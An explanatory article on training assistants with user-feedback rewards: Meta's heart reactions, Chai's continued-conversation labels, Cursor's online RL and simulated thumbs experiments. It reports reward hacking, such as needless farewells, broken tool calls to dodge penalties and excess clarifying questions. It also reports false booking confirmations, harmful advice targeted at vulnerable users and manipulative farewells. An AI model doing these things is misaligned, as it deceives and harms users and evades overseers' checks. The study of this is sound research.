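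This happened because users often give hearts as they finish a conversation, much as they might end a text to a friend with one. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association and scored farewells highly. That was a sensible prediction while users decided when to leave, but during training the chat model could write a farewell at any point and get the higher score whether or not the user was leaving.

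Best-of-N sampling can quickly amplify a rare phrase. If 0.72% of the model's answers contain "bye", then about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one such answer. If the reward model always scored that answer highest, "bye" would appear almost four times as often in the selected answers as in the model's answers overall. The 2.8% figure matches the aggressive version's final rate only by coincidence, since training ran for about 10,000 steps and the reward model did not always favour farewells.

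But extra goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2.1 more responses per hundred than the baseline. If each of these was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%, but the measured increase was 28%. The more cheerful tone probably accounts for much of the rest. Counting "bye" also misses other ways of closing a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts ended responses with a question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user said they were unhappy. The baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring answer said tough times are temporary and listed places to find help.

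A question keeps a conversation going and may get the assistant information it needs for a better answer later. Still, asking fewer questions isn't always a fault, as many people find routine offers of further help tiresome. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the farewell habit could earn more heart reactions in the short term but reduce long-term use. They report how often each of the three versions received hearts but not whether users came back, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra hearts led to higher retention, even though retention was part of the reason for using hearts as a reward.

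Another Meta team found the same pattern in thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They also tended to leave an early clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so a reward model trained on these ratings scored long answers higher than questions. Other reward models based their scores on how pleased the user had sounded earlier, or on the type of conversation, because some types attract more positive reactions than others.

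The CharacterFlywheel team also identified a possible reason for the repeated goodbyes to the user who typed gibberish. They removed emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that emojis could not earn a higher reward, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying emojis from earlier in the conversation. Meta AI's first goodbye likewise became part of the text it was continuing, which may have made another goodbye more likely.

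### What hearts could not teach

P[Love] sometimes marked down valid refusals, because people who ask for something dangerous seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference. They left most of them in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

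The reward model could also barely distinguish true answers from false ones, although a manual review found that users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. This is partly because users often can't check a fact, such as the weekday of the Normandy landings. An 8-billion-parameter reward model may also lack the knowledge to link hearts to accuracy, even when users can tell which answers are true.

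A heart doesn't show where an error is or what the right answer would be, and a missing heart doesn't mean there was an error. Han and colleagues concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for tone and style. Users are good judges of these, at least of whether a reply was pleasant to read. Hearts are therefore a reasonable guide to how an assistant should sound, as long as users aren't rewarding replies for avoiding unwelcome facts.

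### The case for using hearts anyway

Han and colleagues mainly argue that the usual alternative, annotators' judgments, is also biased. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who use the assistant. The helpfulness score that fell came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so some of the drop may reflect a disagreement between annotators and users about what a good reply looks like. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because users don't want an assistant to answer a greeting by saying it was nice chatting.

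Han and colleagues also argue that a company can check before launch whether users will like a new version less, using a reward model that predicts the rate of heart reactions in live use. They recommend this check only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, since P[Love] mostly measures positive tone. The correlation of 0.95 also comes from models that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. It may not hold for a model trained to raise the score, which could do so in ways that don't earn more hearts.

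In this experiment, the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well under that pressure. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures fall within the confidence intervals for the actual increase in hearts. But it was wrong to assume that a response more likely to earn a heart was a better response. Collecting more hearts or training a larger reward model on them would not fix that problem by itself.

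Lambert calls it over-optimization when the training reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to represent eventually falls. Nie and colleagues saw a clear case in their twelfth model. One of their reward models, trained on users' conversations, scored the twelfth model's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate they recorded after launch, yet their measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They also judged models that predict user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Of the reactions they tried, including hearts, they kept only continued conversation and thumbs up, which they used to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning.

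### Rewarding hearts only where the answer is helpful

Han and colleagues found that the simplest defence was to try several weights and choose one that didn't produce visible reward hacking. They preferred the moderate version for this reason, although it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. For future work they propose making helpfulness a condition. One way to write this is

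$$R=\begin{cases} r_{\text{heart}} & \text{if } r_{\text{help}}\ge \tau,\\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a minimum helpfulness score and $r_{\min}$ is lower than any reward a helpful answer can get.

The gibberish example shows how this differs from adding the rewards together. Suppose that asking what the user meant scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while saying goodbye scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the goodbye has the higher total, 0.55 against 0.48. With a minimum helpfulness of 0.5, the goodbye is ineligible, whatever its heart score. If the user had just said goodnight, a farewell would probably meet the minimum, and the heart reward could then raise the score of a warm one above that of a curt one.

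Han and colleagues did not test this proposal, but two experiments on other tasks offer some support for it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared two ways of using an unreliable reward for the individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Blending it with the reward for a correct final answer led to severe reward hacking and lower accuracy than training without it. Accuracy improved when the unreliable reward was used only to filter which answers to train on. *RLMR* (2025), which studied creative writing, always treated answers that broke a stated requirement as negative samples, whatever their literary merit. This worked better than adding the rewards for writing quality and for meeting requirements with fixed weights. The second experiment is closer to Han and colleagues' proposal, since it uses the stricter standard to determine which answers are eligible and the more subjective one to choose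 among them.

The threshold can only be as good as the helpfulness reward model. If the threshold is too low, goodbyes will pass, and if it is too high, hearts will affect hardly any answers. A false answer would still pass if annotators would mistake it for a helpful one, and the version with the friendliest tone would get the highest reward.

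## Behaviour as a reward: returning users and accepted code suggestions

Besides thumbs-up and heart ratings, developers can train on engagement signals such as another message, a return visit or an accepted line of code. Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, used data on whether users continued a conversation to choose its chatbots' replies. This lengthened conversations and brought more users back. The code editor Cursor trains models on whether programmers accept their suggestions and keep their edits. The first of these models made fewer unwanted suggestions, but the rewards for a later one also favoured avoiding difficult work.

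### Continued conversation as a label

On Chai's app, chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make them more engaging without paying annotators to rank thousands of replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

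Irvine and colleagues assumed that a reply was engaging if the user went on talking after it. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply $i$ gets the label

$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N-i\ge K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N-i$ is the number of messages the user sent after it and $K$ is the minimum that counts as continuing. With ten replies and $K=2$, the first eight count as engaging and the last two do not. Requiring two further messages worked better than requiring one, and higher values brought no further gain.

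The label doesn't reflect why a conversation ended. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and unusually many conversations stopped at exactly that length. The last replies before the limit count as failures, however good they were. A reply that provokes "What are you talking about?" counts as a success if the user then sends one more message. A graceful goodbye almost always gets a 0 because the user leaves, so the label is biased against goodbyes, whereas rewarding hearts made Meta's model say goodbye too often.

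Chai trained a small reward model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to predict the label from the recent conversation. Each time a user wrote something, GPT-J generated four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method doesn't change GPT-J's parameters, so the reward model can only choose among replies that GPT-J might have given anyway. Choosing from 16 replies lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computation needed to generate them.

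The researchers tried two other labels. One gave a reply a 0 if the user had pressed a button to replace it with a different reply. The other came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84.3% of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, so the rare bad ratings seem to have been the more useful ones.

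### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai compared versions of the system in A/B tests on its users. A reward model trained on 12 million replies, labelled by whether the conversation continued, made conversations 50.9% longer on average than no reward model. Training on the same number of retry labels made them 20.6% longer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

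Irvine and colleagues left conversations of more than 100 messages out of these averages because a few very long ones would have made the figures unstable. That is statistically reasonable, but it removes the heaviest use from the company's main measure of engagement. On one day in October 2022, roughly 6,400 of about 531,000 conversations (1.2%) ran to more than 500 messages.

To measure retention, Chai tested three reward models on separate groups of new users and counted how many were still using the app on the thirtieth day. The table compares each group with one that had no reward model.

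| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the 12.6-point gap between the first two rows is about twice their combined uncertainty. The advantage of predicting both events over predicting retries alone could easily be due to chance.

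Retry labels may have done more to bring users back because asking for another reply is a deliberate rejection of a particular response, whereas people may continue a conversation out of habit or to complain. But all three models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer rejected replies can't fully explain the difference in how many users returned.

The paper's abstract links conversations up to 70% longer with a rise of more than 30% in retention. In the 30-day experiment, however, the model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. These percentages are relative, and Chai did not publish the baseline. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on the thirtieth day, the best model would have raised that figure to about 13%. The preprint still has the letter X in place of some results, but the retention figures are complete.

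Conversation length also depends on more than the quality of the replies. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. The company still adopted the method. According to Chai's own timeline, the best-of-four system dates from March 2023 and gave a "huge boost" to 30-day retention.

### What Chai did not measure

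Conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention measure how much people used the chatbot or liked its replies. Chai did not ask users about loneliness, sleep or time spent with other people, so its experiments can't show whether users were better off for coming back.

Later research shows that a companion can prolong a conversation against the user's wishes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then sent it a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those of real apps. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the plain goodbye, 3.60 after "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and 1.59 after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

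Curiosity helped explain the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger helped explain the extra messages in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and one wrote "You can't stop me". If that user then sent one more message, the manipulative reply would count as engaging under Chai's labelling.

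In a fourth experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. This may be one reason Chai's longest conversations came with the smallest gain in retention, but Irvine and colleagues did not examine what their chatbots said to people who were leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested six commercially available apps, using GPT-4o to play users who said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers classified the apps' replies, and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Chai's rate was the lowest of the five apps that used these tactics, which does not fit well with the expectation that training on continued conversation produces clinging farewells. However, the test took place about two years after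 Chai's paper, and too little is public about the companies' current training methods to explain the differences.

Longer studies give more reason for concern about retention as a goal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports experiments that varied how relationship-seeking a model's behaviour was. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions reported an intention to seek AI companionship in future that was 5.8 percentage points higher. The effect was greatest when the behaviour was moderately relationship-seeking. A single exposure made no detectable difference a month later, so a test based on one conversation would probably have missed the effect.

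For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. Greater engagement at the second survey went with less time spent with other people in person, which in turn went with lower well-being, so the users who count as successes under a retention metric were not the ones doing best. The researchers allowed for well-being at the first survey, but the indirect associations were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. They also measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people who had less company for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot.

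Companies usually test new models for much shorter periods. Nie and colleagues compared versions of Meta's AI characters in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies, because behavioural data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so using their choices reduced the noise but still trained the models for engagement.

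### What people engage with and what they want

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, and researchers have compared the results with what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 users of Twitter, now called X, recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

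Users rated the engagement-based selection only slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets in the engagement-based selection also expressed considerably more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred this ranking, including its political tweets, which they had rated lower.

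Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap and a likely cause. They compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but their values correlated negatively (−0.15) with those in the posts the algorithm promoted. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched barely or not at all, probably because people often reply to disagree. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

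The evidence on replies is thin, since all the engagement data with measured values came from 961 actions by 149 people. And in a replication, the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values rather than conflicting with them. But the distinction between likes and replies matters for Chai's method, because users continue a conversation by replying. A message to a chatbot, like a reply on X, may be an objection, and Chai's label counts both objections and pleased answers as engagement.

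Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly twenty that user had rated. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer of them came from the user's political opponents. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, which is one reason platforms still rely mostly on engagement.

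### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Behaviour is a better guide when people can inspect what they are accepting and soon find out whether it works. A programmer can read a suggested line, run the program and see it fail. Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next in the editor and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has far more reactions than it could buy from annotators.

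Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor used these reactions to make the model more selective. Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer is about to type. In an illustrative version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

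$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so silence pays better. One with a 60% chance has an expected reward of 0.35. More generally, if acceptance earns $a$ and rejection costs $c$, the break-even point is

$$p=\frac{c}{a+c}.$$

Doubling the penalty for rejection to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%. With no penalty, even a suggestion with a tiny chance of acceptance would be worth showing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to jump to other parts of the code and suggest more there.

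GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly handled the same problem in 2022 with a separate filter. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model, so the decision to suggest something could use everything the model had learned about code.

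The policy-gradient update needs reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model, so each update requires new data. Cursor therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy each one and collect the data for the next step. Most developers at the time released models every few months and trained them on fixed datasets or judgments from paid annotators.

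The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement seems to come mostly from making fewer bad suggestions. Cursor did not publish the original acceptance rate, but this holds whatever it was. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 in place of those 100, and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. The number of rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

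### What a rejection leaves out

Suppose a programmer is writing a function to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and Tab suggests `(f - 30) * 5 / 9`. The 30 should be 32. If she rejects the suggestion, the update makes the whole expression less likely. The lost probability goes mostly to other outputs the model was already likely to produce, which could be no suggestion or another wrong formula.

She then types the correct expression herself. This is a complete correction, but the reward that Cursor describes records only that she rejected the suggestion. The model can still learn the right formula from rewards if it sometimes suggests 32 and programmers accept it. Otherwise, the best it can learn is to make no suggestion, which helps programmers who find wrong suggestions distracting but doesn't make the model better at converting temperatures.

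A programmer accepts a suggestion before she has run the code. If she misses the mistake and presses Tab, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for the wrong formula, even if a test fails ten minutes later. A recorded rejection also may not reflect her opinion of the code. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open system, modelled on Cursor's, that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who thinks for eleven seconds is therefore recorded as rejecting a suggestion she may have been about to accept. Cursor's post doesn't give its rule for counting rejections.

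### Edits that last and edits never attempted

Composer, another of Cursor's models, works on larger tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of real use into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours.

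They use live data mainly because a programmer's computer is much easier to reproduce than the programmer. A simulated user may be satisfied by work that a real one would reject. Signals from live use can also carry more information than the acceptance of a single line. An edit that stays in the code may have passed a test run, which is a much stricter check than a reader's first impression. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

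These gains are small, and the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone can change how people behave, so some of the drop in complaints may be due to speed rather than better code. An edit can also remain because nobody has looked at it since, and this problem is more serious when users cannot see the outcome of an assistant's work.

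Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model tried to use a tool, such as a command for reading a file, but wrote the request incorrectly. As a result, the model learned to produce broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a difficult task 40% of the time, an attempt has an expected reward of −0.2, while a discarded request has a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as negative samples.

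The second gap let the model avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward kept favouring questions even when the model should have started work, and the proportion of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Hearts, by contrast, had pushed Meta's model towards asking fewer questions, and neither reward measured whether the user's request needed one.

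Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely with live users but also harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and the clarifying questions show how a reward can fail it even when it comes from real programmers. Automated tests don't remove the problem either. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from real codebases and rewarded the model for restoring them if the code passed its tests. This large-scale training also led to unexpected reward hacking.

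At the time of the Composer post, users typically responded to a suggested edit within an hour. Cursor expects future models to work alone for several hours before anyone checks on them. A user who returns to a finished task can judge the whole outcome, which makes their feedback more reliable. But a single reward would then cover many more edits and commands, making it even harder to tell which of them went wrong.

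## When some users can be misled: an experiment with simulated thumbs

Programmers soon find out whether suggested code works, but someone who asks a chatbot to book a table may not find out whether it did until they reach the restaurant. Someone who asks whether to start smoking may not know for decades whether the advice was good. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in situations like these. The models learned to confirm bookings they had not made and to encourage harmful habits. When only 2% of simulated users would reward such encouragement, a model learned to recognize them and still gave the others appropriate advice. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that training on thumbs can produce this behavior, but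 not how often it does in real products.

### Learning from unpaired thumbs

Thumbs, like hearts, usually come from users who have seen only one response to a prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, without a separate reward model. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

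KTO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a copy from before training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it calculates

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The difference is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. In the notation of *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related method, the loss for one response is

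$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)) & \text{after a thumbs-down}.\end{cases}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the expected KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly the loss levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable examples. They are equal by default, but a developer can make $\lambda_U$ larger, in keeping with the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

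If we treat $z_0$ as a constant, each thumb changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad u=\beta\,(r_\theta-z_0),$$

with a plus sign and $\lambda_D$ for a thumbs-up, and a minus sign and $\lambda_U$ for a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up makes the whole response more likely, and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. The push is strongest when the response is at the baseline. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Williams and colleagues used, and $\lambda=1$, the multiplier starts at 0.025. It falls to 0.0105 once $r_\theta$ is 20 above the baseline. If the baseline is still near zero, a 100-token response reaches that point when each token has become about 22% more likely on average.

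Like the policy-gradient update, this one applies a single number to the whole response. It also treats users' ratings as accurate. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that every positive example in naturally binary data shows desirable behaviour.

### Conversation, label, retraining

Williams and colleagues repeated KTO on fresh conversations. In most runs, each round had four steps:

1. The current model held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different starting prompt.
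2. A simulated user rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. If there were two replies, the researchers averaged the ratings.
3. The ten highest-rated conversations counted as thumbs up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs down. The other 140 played no part in training.
4. KTO updated the model on these examples, and the next round began with the updated model.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then tested the version with the highest rating, since a developer would probably choose that one.

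The researchers ranked the conversations because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. This makes the thumbs relative, so the ten lowest-rated conversations count as failures even if all 160 went well. Ranking also picks out rare behaviour. If the model produces a certain kind of reply 1% of the time, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 160 conversations contains it. If users love that reply, it will probably be among the ten positive examples.

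### Four settings and 128,000 prompts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and prior safety training. A model of the same type also rated the replies, except in the setting about risky actions, where GPT-4o-mini rated them because Llama's ratings were too unrealistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the starting prompts, and no prompt appeared twice in the same run.

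| Setting | Starting prompts | Situation | What simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | A user feels tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement in half the prompts, advice against it in the other half | To encourage the users who want encouragement |
| Booking help | 12,800 | The chatbot's booking tool fails every time | Replies without errors | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
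| Risky actions | 25,600 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Replies that feel good, after an action that turns out pleasantly | To play down or leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | A liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right user asks for an opinion | Agreement with their ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, Llama behaved acceptably in nearly all cases, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and gave some bad advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one example, a transplant patient asks about skipping a day of the medication that prevents organ rejection, and the trained model answers that one missed dose probably won't make much difference.

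### How honesty earned a thumbs-down

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Williams and colleagues give an example from the booking setting. A user wants a table for two at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The chatbot gets the details from the user and calls its booking tool. The restaurant's reservation system is unavailable, so the tool returns an error and an instruction not to give false information. The user can't see either. The trained chatbot then tells the user it has booked the table for Friday 13 September at 7:30 pm.

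When a booking fails, a chatbot that admits it tends to get a low rating, because the simulated user's instructions include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors". If that rating is among the ten lowest, the honest reply becomes a negative sample and KTO makes it less likely. A chatbot that claims success gets a high rating because the user believes the table is booked, and KTO makes this claim more likely. As a result, the model lies more often in the next round.

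The user has reason to be displeased, since she asked for a table and didn't get one. But the reservation system was at fault, and training can change only what the chatbot writes. Because a thumbs-down doesn't show whether she disliked the news or the reply, training penalizes the sentence that reported the failure.

A correction could make that distinction, but only if the user knew what had happened. She has no reason to correct a confirmation she believes, and by the time she arrives at the restaurant, her thumbs-up may already have been used in training. A program that checked the tool call's result could have rejected the false confirmation at once. Politeness can also hide a failure, when customers thank an agent that hasn't done what they asked.

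The chatbot's standing instructions made concealment easier. They included a reminder that the user would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, and a request to handle errors "gracefully". But they also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful tool call, so the chatbot broke a direct instruction when it gave false confirmations.

The model learned two other ways to avoid admitting the error. Sometimes it asked for more information, as if it had not yet tried to book. At other times it questioned the plan, for instance asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These replies can avoid false statements, which makes them harder to detect.

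### Targeting two users in a hundred

None of the users in the booking setting could see the error. But in therapy conversations, many real people would appreciate being told not to give in to an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They call users gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In conversations about overspending, for example, the gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of it, while the others wanted the chatbot to discourage it.

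Each prompt also contained notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and behaved appropriately with the rest. It gave gameable users about as much harmful advice as when they made up a much larger share of users.

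Some invented ratings show why the notes matter. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and candid advice a 3, while the others give encouragement a 2 and candid advice an 8. If a proportion $p$ of users is gameable and the model can't tell the groups apart, the average ratings are

$$\text{encouragement: } 2+7p,\qquad \text{candid advice: } 8-5p.$$

Encouraging everyone gets a higher average rating than being candid with everyone only if more than half the users are gameable. But if the model can distinguish gameable users from the rest, it gets the highest average by encouraging them and being candid with everyone else, however few gameable users there are. With $p=0.02$, switching from candid advice for everyone to this selective policy raises the average rating from 7.90 to 8.02, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

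Average measures of harm are no more revealing. If the model harms every gameable user and nobody else, 2% of conversations are harmful, and a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Yet 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million.

The researchers argue in a blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a small fraction of its training text mentions it. Similarly, a popular product could supply enough examples from a very small minority of users, if something in the conversations distinguishes those users.

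The trained models could change their advice completely when only the character notes changed. One model, trained with 10% gameable users, advised a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days. It encouraged him to take the drug again when the notes described him as too dependent on the chatbot, but discouraged him and suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as willing to consider what his addiction had done to his family.

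In further experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers changed the clues that the model could use:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes associated gameable users with red and the others with blue. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious.
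- **Subtle differences in wording.** Without any notes, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but had no trouble after two turns.
- **No initial difference.** When both groups started with identical prompts, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The last result shows that targeting can also harm people who would have preferred candid advice. The colour experiment shows that a developer can't prevent targeting just by removing obvious signs of vulnerability from a user's profile, because other details may correlate with what the user rewards.

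### Safety data, vetoes and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into every round of training. They used public collections of paired responses, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and labelled the preferred response in each pair as positive and the other as negative. Adding this data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

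They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This worked better in some settings, but no version of the veto was best in all of them. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users would eventually have discovered the false claims, but they might never notice this persuasion.

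Vetoes failed for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini recognized most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions, but among the replies it allowed, users still rated the slightly more encouraging ones higher. The model being trained extrapolated from these differences and produced replies far more harmful than those it had trained on. According to the blog post, GPT-4o-mini eventually vetoed almost every therapy conversation. Second, in the other two settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognize the subtler forms of manipulation.

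Standard tests often failed to detect the change too. The researchers gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. Their scores were often close to the original model's, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Safety data improved the scores but left the harmful advice largely intact, so a developer who relied on these tests might have concluded that the mitigation had worked.

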